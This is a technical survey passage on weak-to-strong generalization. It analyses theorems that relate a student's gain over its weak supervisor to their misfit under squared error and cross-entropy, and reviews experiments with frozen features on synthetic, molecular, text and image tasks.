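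This range is for the worst case. Even with a large $r$, the equality holds if $r$ is unrelated to $u$. Random measurement error in the true answers, for example, belongs to $r$ because no head can reproduce it. The supervisor cannot predict this error on fresh examples either, so its average product with $u$ is zero. It raises both models' errors by the same amount and cancels from the gain. The equality therefore does not require full realizability, as long as the part of the truth the head cannot fit is unrelated to the part of the weak labels it drops.

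The assumption fails most clearly when the supervisor is the better model. Charikar and colleagues tested this by swapping the networks in their synthetic tasks, where the supervisor's representation normally came from a 2-layer network and the student's from an 8-layer network. The labels were now almost correct, so $u$ was almost the same as $r$, and the formula predicts a gain of about misfit − 2 × misfit, or minus the misfit. Their new plot was a mirror image of the original, with the student doing worse than the supervisor by about the misfit.

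### Theorem 2: imperfect features and limited data

Charikar and colleagues relax two of the assumptions in Theorem 2. The best head now has an error of $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, and the student minimises its squared error on only $n$ weakly labelled examples. The region must still be convex. The theorem also requires the outputs of the truth, the supervisor and every possible student to stay within fixed limits, which for a linear head means limiting the weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of examples,

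$$\text{student's error} \le \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit} + O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + O\!\left(\Big(\frac{C}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right) + O\!\left(\Big(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}\Big)^{1/4}\right).$$

The constant $C$ measures how complex the set of possible heads is, and $O(\cdot)$ means "at most some constant times". The theorem does not give a value for either constant, so it describes how the error terms shrink but not how large they are in a given experiment.

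The $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ term comes from replacing the truth with the best head, which is in the region, so the projection argument applies to it exactly. The proof then returns to the truth using the triangle inequality, which concerns distances, while errors are squared distances. Moving one corner of the triangle by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ can change the square of a side by an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

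That matters because $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is much larger than $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. In the three-coordinate example, if the truth is (2, 1, 0.1), the best head's error is only 0.01, but the gain falls from 4 to 3.6. Features that are almost good enough can therefore leave a visible gap between gain and misfit. The example also shows that $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ cannot be replaced with $\varepsilon$ in general.

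The terms in $n$ account for the difference between the best head for the training sample and the best head for all inputs. With bounded outputs, the average loss on the sample is within about $n^{-1/2}$ of the true average for every head at once, so the trained head's misfit is at most about that much above the minimum. By the projection argument, the squared distance between the trained student and the ideal one is no larger than this excess. The distance is therefore at most of order $n^{-1/4}$, and the student's error can change in proportion to it. At this rate, halving the error term takes 16 times as many weak labels.

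For ridge regression on frozen features, Li and Cai bound the distance between the trained student and its infinite-data version by a term of order $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. Halving that term takes four times as many labels. Actual students may converge faster, since the theorem gives only an upper bound.

The error terms can also be too large for the theorem to be useful. On a dataset of molecular solubility, Charikar and colleagues subtracted the misfit from the error of one weak model and got an average of −0.89. A squared error cannot be negative, and the student's was 1.39, so the gain was about 2.28 less than the misfit. They take such negative values as a sign that the error terms are not negligible, but the figures alone do not show whether the features or the amount of data made the error terms large.

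More weak labels make the relation between gain and misfit more exact, but they do not necessarily increase the gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a supervisor and a student that are both linear models with the same features and training rule. The student beats the supervisor only for an intermediate number of weak labels. With too few, it learns too little about the task, and with too many, it inherits the supervisor's noise. With unlimited weak labels, such a student can copy its supervisor exactly, in which case gain still equals misfit because both are zero.

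### What an experiment should show if an assumption fails

Each assumption affects the plot of gain against misfit differently. The table assumes that gain is on the vertical axis.

| Situation | Expected position of the points |
|---|---|
| All assumptions hold, unrestricted linear head | On the diagonal |
| All assumptions hold, but the region has edges | On or above the diagonal |
| The head cannot express the truth | On either side, by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon\cdot\text{misfit}}$ for an unrestricted linear head |
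| Too few weak labels | Usually below the diagonal, and closer to it as labels are added |
| Strong regularization or early stopping | On either side, even with unlimited labels |
| The region is not convex | On either side, with no general limit |

With too few labels, the points usually fall below the diagonal because sampling noise in the student raises misfit and lowers gain. Suppose an ideal linear student would have a gain and a misfit of 0.5 each, and the small sample adds random variation with a mean square of 0.1 to its outputs. If this variation is unrelated to the student's other errors, misfit rises to 0.6 and gain falls to 0.4, which puts the point 0.2 below the diagonal.

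Several of these failures can look alike on a single plot, but a researcher can tell them apart by changing the experiment. If the points move towards the diagonal as the number of weak labels grows, the sample was too small. If the label-free part of the cross term stays far from zero, the training did not produce a projection. If neither explains the gap, they can train a strong ceiling model on plenty of true labels and estimate $\varepsilon$ from its error. A small $\varepsilon$ would rule out the features as the cause of a large gap, but a large $\varepsilon$ would not prove that they caused it, since the error might be random noise that cancels from the gain.

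Non-convexity is harder to diagnose because it may not cause a gap between gain and misfit. Charikar and colleagues made the region non-convex by adding a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) after the linear head. When they repeated one of their synthetic experiments with each function, the gain still followed the misfit closely. Convexity guarantees that the student can take a small step towards the truth, but some non-convex regions also allow such a step, or something close to it. Xu and colleagues assume neither convexity nor realizability, but their result has an extra error term and holds only on average over trained models.

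## Regression with a frozen strong model and a trained head

Charikar and colleagues tested the relation between gain and misfit in the setting their theorem covers, where the model predicts a number, the loss is squared error and training changes only a linear head. They used synthetic tasks, three molecular datasets and two text datasets. The gain almost equaled the misfit on the synthetic tasks. On the real data, the gain was usually smaller than the misfit, sometimes much smaller.

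### Synthetic tasks

In the synthetic tasks, a five-layer network with random weights serves as the perfect representation. It turns eight input numbers into 16 features, and each task is to predict some weighted sum of those features. The experiment has three versions, which differ in where the two models get their own features:

- Realizable: the student uses the true network itself. The supervisor is a 2-layer network that learns its features by pretraining on 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each.
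- Pretrained: the supervisor is again a 2-layer network and the student is an 8-layer one. Both learn their features from 10 tasks.
- Perturbed: both models are copies of the true network with random noise in every weight. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 for the supervisor and 0.01 for the student.

The features then stay fixed. For each of 100 new tasks, the supervisor's head trains on 2,000 true labels. It then labels 2,000 new inputs, and the student's head trains on those labels. Each task gives one point on the plot of gain against misfit. In all three versions, the points lie almost exactly on the diagonal. Misfits reach about 0.35 in the realizable version and about 0.3 in the other two.

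In the realizable version, the theorem's assumptions nearly hold by construction, because the student can express the true function exactly and has 2,000 labels to train a head that weights only 16 features. The result was therefore almost certain, and the plot mainly confirms that training converged.

The pretrained version is a better test. The labels of ten tasks depend on only ten combinations of the true network's 16 features, so pretraining may not teach either network everything a new task requires. The gain can still equal the misfit if the part of the truth that the student can't express is small or unrelated to what the student dropped from the weak labels. The plot suggests that at least one of these conditions held.

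All the synthetic runs used the same random seed, so the 100 points in each plot share one true network and one pair of models and differ only in the task. They are good evidence that the relation holds across tasks for that pair, but another pair might have given more scatter.

### Swapping the supervisor and the student

Charikar and colleagues also had the model with better features label data for the one with worse features in the pretrained and perturbed versions. The plots became mirror images of the originals, and a student with a misfit of 0.5 ended up about 0.5 worse than its supervisor. Misfits ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 in the pretrained version and from about 0.1 to 0.8 in the perturbed one.

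The formula gain = misfit − 2𝔼[*ru*] from the previous section predicts this. The supervisor is nearly correct, so most of the information the student drops from the supervisor's labels is correct.

Without true labels, nobody could use the misfit to tell the two experiments apart. A student with a misfit of 0.2 gained about 0.2 in the original runs and lost about 0.2 in the reversed ones. Misfit can therefore be used to forecast the change only if we already know which model has the better features for the task.

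The reversed plots also help rule out the possibility that gain matched misfit in the original plots only because the students made almost no errors, which would be enough to make the two close. The original plots don't show the students' errors. In the reversed pretrained runs, the 2-layer network's error exceeded the 8-layer network's by up to about 0.7, so its error on some tasks was at least that large. When the 2-layer network was the supervisor, its students improved on it by at most about 0.3. If the tasks were similarly hard in both runs, the students on the hardest tasks still had more than half of their supervisor's error, and the gain matched the misfit there too.

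### When the larger network has the worse features

A larger network can also end up with the worse features when it is still the student. Charikar and colleagues went back to the 2-layer supervisor and the 8-layer student, but cut the pretraining from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. The later stages kept their 2,000 examples per task.

The gains turned negative, as in the reversed runs. Charikar and colleagues explain that when pretraining data is scarce, the simpler network learns the better representation. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features, not its size.

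The losses were smaller than the misfits this time, reaching about 0.3 in the plot while the misfits reached about 0.5. By the same formula, a student loses the full misfit only if its supervisor is nearly perfect. This supervisor had also pretrained on very little data, so some of what the student dropped was wrong. For a misfit of 0.5 and a gain of −0.3, the average of *ru* is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a perfect supervisor.

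### Nonlinear heads

To see what happens without convexity, Charikar and colleagues repeated the pretrained version with a nonlinear function after the linear layer. They tried the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1; tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1; and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The average of two sigmoid heads is generally not another sigmoid head, so the set of functions the student can learn is no longer convex.

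The gain still followed the misfit closely with all three functions. The misfits reached about 0.35 with ReLU, as they did with linear heads, but only about 0.07 with tanh and 0.01 with sigmoid.

The likely reason is geometric. With a smooth nonlinear function such as tanh, the functions the student can learn form a curved surface instead of a flat plane. Once training converges, no small change in the weights brings the student closer to the supervisor, so the line between them meets the surface at a right angle. If the truth lies on the same surface and close to the student, the surface between them is almost flat, and the triangle's angle at the student is still about 90 degrees. In this experiment the truth was nearly on the surface, because the tasks used the same nonlinear function as the heads.

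Xu and colleagues give a different condition, which doesn't depend on the shape of the surface. It requires that many different supervisors could have produced the same trained student, and that the student's output on every input is the average of those supervisors' outputs. With squared error, the cross term then averages to zero over the supervisors, so the average gain equals the average misfit. Individual points can still be far from the diagonal, so this doesn't explain why all 100 were close to it.

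These runs suggest that the relation can hold even when convexity fails mildly. They give no evidence about full fine-tuning, because the student only learned how to weight 16 fixed features. Full fine-tuning changes millions of weights and lets the student build new features that reproduce its supervisor's mistakes.

### Molecules

For the molecular experiments, the student was MolBERT, a 12-layer language model pretrained for 100 epochs on molecules written as text. Its supervisors were eight 2-layer transformers, from 8 to 96 units wide, pretrained for only two epochs. The tasks were to predict how well a molecule dissolves in water (the ESOL dataset), how much energy it releases when it moves into water (FreeSolv) and how much more readily it dissolves in fat than in water (Lipop). Each dataset had three training/test splits, so with eight supervisors each plot has 24 points.

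Charikar and colleagues write that the misfit accurately characterizes the gain here too, but the averages they use to rank supervisors give more mixed support. For each supervisor, they report the student's error and the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Subtracting the second from the first gives the misfit minus the gain, which is how far the point lies below the diagonal. The misfit exceeds the gain for all 24 combinations of dataset and supervisor.

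To judge whether a shortfall is large, it helps to know how large it would be if the theory contributed nothing. In the notation of the earlier sections, every student satisfies

$$\text{misfit} - \text{gain} = 2\,\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[(s-y)(w-y)].$$

The theory for linear heads predicts that the two terms on the right cancel. If the student's errors were unrelated to the supervisor's, the last term would be zero, and the shortfall would be twice the student's error. The final column of the table shows where the results fall on a scale from the theory's prediction (0%) to this alternative (100%).

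| Dataset | Student's squared error | Misfit minus gain | Share of twice the student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 1.39 to 3.44 | 1.14 to 3.43 | 35% to 82% |
| FreeSolv | 3.84 to 10.45 | 0.09 to 6.53 | 1% to 52% |
| Lipop | 1.07 to 1.24 | 0.04 to 0.17 | 2% to 8% |

Lipop fits the theory well, but ESOL does not. The FreeSolv results are noisy. Their best match comes from the supervisor that is 24 units wide, but the difference between its error and misfit has a standard deviation of 4.9 across the three splits, so the match may be due to chance.

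The FreeSolv plot can look better than these numbers because its axes run to 200. A gain near 200 means the supervisor's squared error was at least that large, while the students' errors averaged between 4 and 10. A shortfall of 5 is barely visible on that scale, and almost any reasonable student of such a bad supervisor would fall near the diagonal.

The small amount of data probably explains part of the shortfall. MolBERT's representation has 768 numbers, so the head has at least 768 weights to learn. Lipop has about 4,200 molecules, but ESOL has only about 1,100 and FreeSolv about 640. With so few labels, sampling noise in the student tends to put the points below the diagonal. Consistent with this explanation, Lipop is the dataset closest to the diagonal.

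The students performed far below what their features allow. In *Molecular representation learning with language models and domain-relevant auxiliary tasks* (2020), which introduced MolBERT, a support vector machine trained on the same kind of frozen features with true labels had squared errors of about 0.30 on ESOL, 2.3 on FreeSolv and 0.36 on Lipop. The best weakly supervised students had errors of 1.39, 3.84 and 1.07. A support vector machine can be more flexible than a linear head, so these figures are not exactly the students' strong ceiling, but they show that MolBERT's features contained much information that the students did not learn to use from the weak labels.

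### Essays and reviews

The essay dataset contains essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Graders scored each essay from 1 to 5 on cohesion, syntax, vocabulary, phraseology, grammar and conventions. Charikar and colleagues treated each score as a separate task. The student was a standard BERT model with 110 million parameters, and the supervisors were 16 smaller BERT models.

Charikar and colleagues report that the plots largely follow the same trend as the others, but the gains were clearly smaller than the misfits. Misfits reached about 0.12 on vocabulary and about 0.40 on conventions, while gains reached only about 0.06 and 0.20. A larger misfit still went with a larger gain, but using the misfit as the predicted gain would have overestimated the gain by a factor of about two at the top of those two plots. The six plots are not independent, since they use the same essays and the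 same models.

The other text task was to predict the 0-to-4 score that accompanied a French review of a public service. The student was CamemBERT-large, a French language model with 335 million parameters, and its eight supervisors were smaller models from the CamemBERT and FlauBERT families.

In the French plot, both misfit and gain extend to about 70, which is strange for a five-point scale. Giving every review a 2 would produce a squared error of at most 4, so if the plot uses the original scale, some of the supervisors were far worse than a constant guess. Even a student that ignored its labels and always answered 2 would gain a lot on such a supervisor, and its point would probably fall fairly close to the diagonal. The plot is therefore weak evidence for the theory, however well its points line up.

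The largest student in these experiments was CamemBERT-large, which has 335 million parameters. Charikar and colleagues say that much larger regression experiments are needed.

### Later work on regression

Later studies have mostly examined when a student improves on its supervisor, without plotting the gain against the misfit, but some of their results show where the relation should hold.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a student that can copy its supervisor completely if it trains for long enough. Both models have a layer of random, fixed features and a trainable head, but the supervisor has a limited number of features and the student has infinitely many. If training stops at the right time, the student's error is roughly the square of the supervisor's, when the true function has a mean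 square of 1. The paper's formulas, which assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, closely match simulations.

Suppose the supervisor's error is 0.01. The theory then implies roughly the following values during the student's training:

| Stage of training | Misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step, when the student outputs zero | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| At a good stopping time | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
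| After unlimited training | 0 | 0 |

At the good stopping time, the student has copied the components of the supervisor's output needed to represent the truth and almost nothing else. This makes it very close to a projection, so the gain and the misfit are nearly equal. The misfit falls throughout training, while the gain rises from −0.99 to slightly above zero and then returns to zero. A single misfit value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing when training stopped.

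Even when the student trains to convergence, a shortage of labels can produce misfit without gain. In the linear model of Zeinalpour and Najafi, a student with at least as many labels as features copies its supervisor exactly. With fewer labels there is some misfit, but the student may do better or worse than its supervisor. Which happens depends partly on how quickly the feature variances fall from largest to smallest. If they fall slowly, the student improves on its supervisor at any fixed ratio of labels to features below one. If they fall faster, the student improves only when that ratio is above a threshold, and does worse than its supervisor below it. This could matter for datasets like FreeSolv, which has fewer molecules than MolBERT has features.

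A student can also match its weak labels perfectly in training and still have a misfit on fresh examples. Xue and colleagues construct a case in which the supervisor's one useful feature is a mixture of truth and noise. The student has a feature that equals the truth, along with many features of pure noise. It uses the noise features to memorise the supervisor's errors on the training examples, but those features have almost no effect on its outputs for new examples. When the supervisor's feature is 60% signal, the supervisor outputs 0.6 times the truth plus noise with a variance of 0.24 on fresh examples, and the student outputs 0.6 times the truth. The supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student's is 0.16, so gain and misfit are both 0.24, even though the training loss is almost zero.

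Xue and colleagues also repeated the molecular experiment with 150 supervisors instead of eight. They varied the supervisors' width and pretraining time and again trained linear heads on MolBERT's features. They tried to predict the student's error from a measure of the two models' representations, and the measure correlated strongly with the error on all three datasets. They didn't compare the error with the misfit, so the experiment doesn't show whether the shortfall on ESOL would persist with more supervisors.

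*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) estimates people's ages from photographs, using 23,708 faces aged 0 to 116. The student is CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and the supervisors are five ResNet image classifiers of different depths. Over ten runs, the student tended to recover more of the performance gap when its features overlapped less with the supervisor's. This is consistent with the idea that a student improves by failing to reproduce its supervisor's errors. But the share of the gap recovered also depends on the strong ceiling, so a higher share doesn't establish that the gain was larger or that it equaled the misfit.

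## Classification with a frozen strong model and trained heads

Most of the tasks in Burns and colleagues' experiments were classification, in which a model chooses among fixed answers and trains on cross-entropy. Charikar and colleagues' theorem covers only squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended it to cross-entropy in 2025 and tested the result on language and image models, again with frozen representations. Students with more misfit had a lower loss. But on real data the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, and under the theorem it should be at least as large.

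### Pythagoras's theorem for cross-entropy

The squared-error proof relies on a version of Pythagoras's theorem, which also holds for a wider family of measures, the Bregman divergences. Each one starts from a bowl-shaped function $\psi$. Draw the tangent to its curve at $q$. The divergence is the height of the curve above that tangent at $p$:

$$D(p,q) = \psi(p) - \psi(q) - \psi'(q)\,(p-q).$$

If $\psi(p)=p^2$, this height is $(p-q)^2$. If $\psi(p)=p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, the negative of the entropy, the height is $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ for a yes-or-no question. The slope of the second $\psi$ is the logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can be any real number. A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2.

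As before, $w$ and $s$ are the probabilities that the supervisor and the student give to "yes". The truth $y$ can now be any probability, as well as 0 or 1. Multiplying out the definitions gives

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(s\,\|\,w)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(y-s)(\text{logit}\,s-\text{logit}\,w)\big].$$

In the earlier example, where $w$ is 0.6, $s$ is 0.9 and the right answer is "yes", the reverse misfit is 0.23 and the last term is 0.1 × 1.79 = 0.18. They add up to the gain of 0.41.

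The last term is the cross term for classification, and again we only need to show that it can't be negative. The proof assumes that the outputs the student can learn form a convex set containing the truth, and that the student has minimised the reverse misfit. A small step from the student towards the truth changes the reverse misfit at a rate equal to the cross term. As with squared error, this rate can't be negative at the minimum, so the gain is at least the reverse misfit.

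The argument depends on the student's output coming first in the KL divergence. If the student minimises the forward misfit instead, the same small step changes that misfit at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(y-s)(s-w)}{s(1-s)}\right].$$

This average is nonnegative at the minimum, but the cross term weights the inputs differently and can still be negative. Squared error doesn't depend on the order of its arguments, so regression doesn't have this problem.

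In *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao and colleagues proved a similar inequality for reverse KL at about the same time. Without realizability, the inequality has an extra error term on the order of the square root of the strong ceiling's error.

Realizability here has the slightly different meaning that some head outputs the correct probability for every input, such as 0.7 for a kind of review that is positive 70% of the time, without having to predict every individual label. Because $y$ appears in the identity only as a multiplier, random variation in the labels around the correct probability averages out of the gain.

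### Why softmax heads break convexity

A classification head computes weighted sums of the features and turns them into probabilities with a function called softmax. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. As with the sigmoid heads in the regression experiments, the average of two softmax heads is usually not another softmax head.

For example, suppose a head has a single weight $a$ and each input has a single feature, which is 1 for the first input and 3 for the second. The head outputs $\sigma(a)$ and $\sigma(3a)$. With $a=0$ the outputs are 0.50 and 0.50, and with $a=2$ they are 0.88 and 0.998. The average of these two heads outputs 0.69 and 0.75. A single head that outputs 0.69 on the first input has to output 0.92 on the second, so no value of $a$ produces the average.

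This can make the student worse than its supervisor. Suppose the head with $a=2$ gives the true probabilities and the supervisor outputs 0.65 and 0.45. The single head closest to the supervisor in reverse KL has a weight of almost zero, so it outputs about 0.50 on both inputs. Realizability holds and the student has minimized its reverse KL to the supervisor, but its loss against the true probabilities is higher than the supervisor's.

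| Student | Outputs | Reverse misfit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.026 | −0.042 |
| Best weighted average of heads | 0.61 and 0.48 | 0.003 | 0.013 |

In the second row, the student may average several heads. It combines one that has a very large weight and outputs nearly 1 on both inputs with another that outputs 0.33 and 0.11. The set of all such averages is convex, so the theorem applies, and the gain is larger than the misfit.

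### Training a weighted average of k heads

Mulgund and Pabbaraju turn this into a training method. On top of the frozen representation they put $k$ softmax heads, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and give each a positive weight $\lambda_j$, with weights that add up to 1. Training adjusts the heads and the weights together to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\text{KL}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j f_j\,\Big\|\,w\Big)\Big].$$

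With $k$ heads and $c$ classes, they prove that

$$\text{gain} \ge \text{reverse misfit} - O\!\left(\sqrt{c/k}\right).$$

The theorem still assumes realizability and also requires regularized heads, so that no head can give an answer a probability too close to zero.

Reproducing every possible average exactly could take one more head than there are inputs, which is impractical. The proof shows that a moderate number of heads comes close:

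1. Take the ideal average, which may use any number of heads.
2. Draw $k$ heads from it at random, with probabilities equal to their weights, and average them equally. The expected misfit of this smaller average exceeds the ideal one by at most a constant divided by $k$. Some particular choice of $k$ heads must do at least that well.
3. A student whose misfit is that close to the minimum has outputs close to the ideal ones. Its loss can change in proportion to the remaining distance, which shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{k}$.

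The theorem's error term can be too large for the bound to be useful. The main error term in the proof is $\rho^{3/2}\sqrt{c/4k}$, where $c$ is the number of classes and $k$ is the number of heads. To get $\rho$, we find the largest value of one over a class's probability that any head can produce on each input, average this over the inputs, and take the largest average among the classes. Since the $c$ probabilities add up to 1, $\rho$ is at least $c$, so the term is at least $c^2/(2\sqrt{k})$. With 100 heads, this lower bound is 0.2 for two classes and 5 for ten. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful in that case. Mulgund and Pabbaraju note that the relationship in their experiments seems significantly tighter than the bound.

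Their method is also harder to optimise. It minimises reverse KL, which is not convex in the weights, so training can stop at a worse solution than the theorem assumes. Training one softmax head on ordinary cross-entropy is a convex problem, so a good optimiser finds the best weights.

### What standard training guarantees

Standard training minimises the forward misfit, usually with one head. Another form of the same theorem covers this case, but for a different kind of error.

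The KL divergence between two probabilities is also a Bregman divergence between their logits, with the arguments in the opposite order:

$$D_{\psi}(p,q) = D_{\psi^*}(\text{logit}\,q,\ \text{logit}\,p), \qquad \psi^*(z)=\ln(1+e^z).$$

When the forward misfit $\text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$ is written as a divergence between logits, the student comes first, which is the order required for the projection argument. A head's logits are weighted sums of the features, so the logits that heads can produce form a convex set. This set has no edges if the weights can take any value.

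Writing out the identity for logits gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(w\,\|\,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(s\,\|\,y)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{logit}\,y-\text{logit}\,s)(s-w)\big].$$

Once an unrestricted head has minimised the forward misfit, the average product of $s-w$ with every feature is zero. Otherwise a small change to that feature's weight would improve the fit. Under realizability, $\text{logit}\,y-\text{logit}\,s$ is itself a weighted sum of the features, so the last term is zero too. That leaves

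$$\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(w\,\|\,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(s\,\|\,y)] = \mathbb{E}[\text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)].$$

This equality is exact and requires only one head and an easy training problem. But the error on the left is $\text{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{truth})$, while the usual test loss is $\text{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{student})$ plus a constant, so a student can improve on one and get worse on the other.

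In the example with two inputs, forward training gives the single head a weight of exactly zero, so it outputs 0.50 on both. Its average $\text{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{truth})$ is lower than the supervisor's by 0.025, exactly the forward misfit, but its usual loss is 0.042 higher. The student does worse than the supervisor on the input where the truth is 0.88 and better on the one where it is 0.998. The improvement on the near-certain input outweighs the decline on the other, but only when the student comes first in the KL divergence, because that order heavily penalises any probability on an almost impossible answer.

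When all the probabilities are close together and none is near 0 or 1, the two errors are nearly equal, both about $(p-q)^2/(2p(1-p))$. A forward guarantee is then informative about the usual loss too. But on an ordinary test set the labels are 0 or 1 and $\text{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{truth})$ is infinite, so nobody can check the equality directly.

Xu and colleagues prove inequalities that hold on average over trained models, for both directions of KL divergence. For the usual loss, the error term is zero if the student's logits equal the average logits of all the supervisors that could have produced that student. For the loss with the student first, the error term is zero if the student's probabilities equal the average probabilities of those supervisors.

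In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations*, Yao and colleagues assume that the outputs, rather than the logits, form a convex set, and they need an additional condition to prove the forward inequality. They tested both directions on synthetic regression tasks with frozen features. Each model output a positive number for every input, and they rescaled these outputs to sum to 1 over all inputs. Gain was close to misfit in both directions, with the errors taken in the matching order. The additional condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least for these tasks.

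### Synthetic classes

Mulgund and Pabbaraju first adapted the pretrained version of the synthetic regression experiment, keeping its 2-layer supervisor, 8-layer student and 100 new tasks. Each task now involved predicting the probabilities of $c$ classes, and the student trained a weighted average of 100 heads with reverse KL as the loss. The ground truth for each input was a probability for every class rather than a single correct label.

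The experiment used 2, 10, 50 and 100 classes. In all four cases the points lay close to the diagonal, where gain equals misfit, with more scatter at 100 classes. The theorem only guarantees that the gain is at least the misfit, up to its error term, and the proof doesn't imply that the two are equal for an average of softmax heads. The near-equality is therefore an experimental result, as it was for the nonlinear regression heads.

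Mulgund and Pabbaraju connect the scatter at 100 classes with the error term. They kept $k$ at 100, so $c/k$ rose from 0.02 to 1 across the four experiments. This increase fits the direction of the trend, but the bound is far too loose to predict the amount of scatter.

As in the regression experiments, the student's features came from pretraining on closely related tasks, so the student could probably represent most of the true function. These runs are good evidence that the argument also holds for cross-entropy when its assumptions are nearly met. They don't show how often real models meet those assumptions.

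### Language and image models

For the language experiments, GPT-2 supervised three larger models from the same family: GPT-2 medium, large and XL. The four datasets came from the code that OpenAI released with the original weak-to-strong paper:

- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage.
- SciQ has science exam questions.
- CosmosQA tests commonsense understanding of short narratives.
- Amazon Polarity has positive and negative product reviews.

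Mulgund and Pabbaraju left out the code's fifth dataset, Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies, because the earlier results on it were very noisy and no model seemed to beat random guessing.

Mulgund and Pabbaraju followed the usual procedure with frozen features. For each student, they trained 100 heads to minimize reverse KL, with a penalty on large weights. They repeated this training from ten random starting points and averaged the results.

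Every student had a lower test loss than its supervisor. Larger students had more misfit and a lower loss on all four datasets. Accuracy held steady or rose with student size on every dataset except BoolQ.

In the image experiments, AlexNet supervised two students pretrained without labels, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/8. On both CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes), the student with the larger misfit had lower loss and higher accuracy.

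Misfit rises with student size, although the larger representation alone would tend to reduce it. The representation grows from 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium to 1,600 in XL, which gives the head more features for fitting the weak labels. The rise is consistent with larger models having features better suited to the task than to the supervisor's errors, though the penalty and the difficult training problem could also leave some misfit.

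But the trends rest on very few models. Each dataset has one supervisor, with three students for language and two for images. If misfit and loss were unrelated, two students would still fall in the predicted order half the time, and three would do so one time in six. The datasets are also not independent tests, because the same students appear in each. The ten repetitions vary only the heads' initialization, so the error bars don't measure how results would change with a different supervisor or student.

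Model size could also explain the result. Within a dataset, all the language students have the same supervisor, so ranking them by gain is the same as ranking them by test loss. Ranking them by size would have given the same order as ranking them by misfit. To show that misfit adds information beyond size, an experiment would need a set of students for which the two predict different top performers.

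Accuracies on the language datasets were lower than those of Burns and colleagues. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this partly to training only the heads, whereas Burns and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, and partly to having a harder training problem. On ImageNet, ViT-B/8 did better than the 64.2% that Burns and colleagues got with a single head and standard cross-entropy. The new method changed both the number of heads and the direction of the KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

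### The gain falls short of the misfit

Under the theorem, the gain (the reduction in loss) should be at least as large as the misfit, not just rise with it. On the real datasets the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, so using the misfit as a guaranteed minimum would have overestimated the improvement. Most of the real regression data showed the same pattern.

Too few heads could be one cause of the shortfall, because the theorem permits a shortfall that shrinks as $k$ grows. Mulgund and Pabbaraju trained the largest student for each dataset, GPT-2 XL or ViT-B/8, with 1, 10, 50 and 100 heads. On every dataset except ImageNet, the difference between misfit and gain shrank steadily as they added heads. Adding heads beyond a certain point had little effect. The number of heads therefore explains some of the shortfall at $k=1$ but probably not much of what remains at $k=100$.

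Some of that reduction may also come from misfit falling while the student's loss stays the same. A student with 100 heads can reproduce the predictions of any student with one head, so the lowest misfit it can reach in training is never higher. A plot of only the difference between misfit and gain doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from lower misfit and how much from a better student.

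On ImageNet the difference did not shrink in this way. Mulgund and Pabbaraju suspect that its 1,000 classes dominate the error term, since even with 100 heads $\sqrt{c/k}$ is about 3.2, compared with 0.14 for two classes. But $\sqrt{c/k}$ still falls tenfold as the number of heads rises from 1 to 100, whatever the number of classes. A large $c$ therefore makes the theorem uninformative about ImageNet but doesn't explain why the difference did not shrink.

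### Replacing the truth with the best strong model

Mulgund and Pabbaraju believe that a significant reason for the shortfall is that realizability fails. Their strong models still had a substantial test loss when trained on true labels. This suggests that they are right but doesn't prove it, because some of that loss may come from unpredictable labels, which cause no shortfall.

They therefore repeated the comparison, replacing the true labels on the test set with the predictions of the best strong model trained on true labels. They recomputed the supervisor's and the student's losses against those predictions. The misfit then matched the gain much better, and the combined plot for the real datasets looked more like the synthetic ones.

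The identity for cross-entropy shows what the substitution does. Let $p$ be the best strong model's output and $r=y-p$ the part of the truth that it misses. The gain splits into three terms:

$$\text{gain} = \text{reverse misfit} + \mathbb{E}\big[(p-s)(\text{logit}\,s-\text{logit}\,w)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[r\,(\text{logit}\,s-\text{logit}\,w)\big].$$

Replacing $y$ with $p$ sets $r$ to zero, which removes the last term and leaves the others unchanged. The middle term cannot be negative if the student can represent $p$ and training has found the minimum over a convex set. So if the gain matches the misfit after the substitution, the last term accounts for most of the original shortfall.

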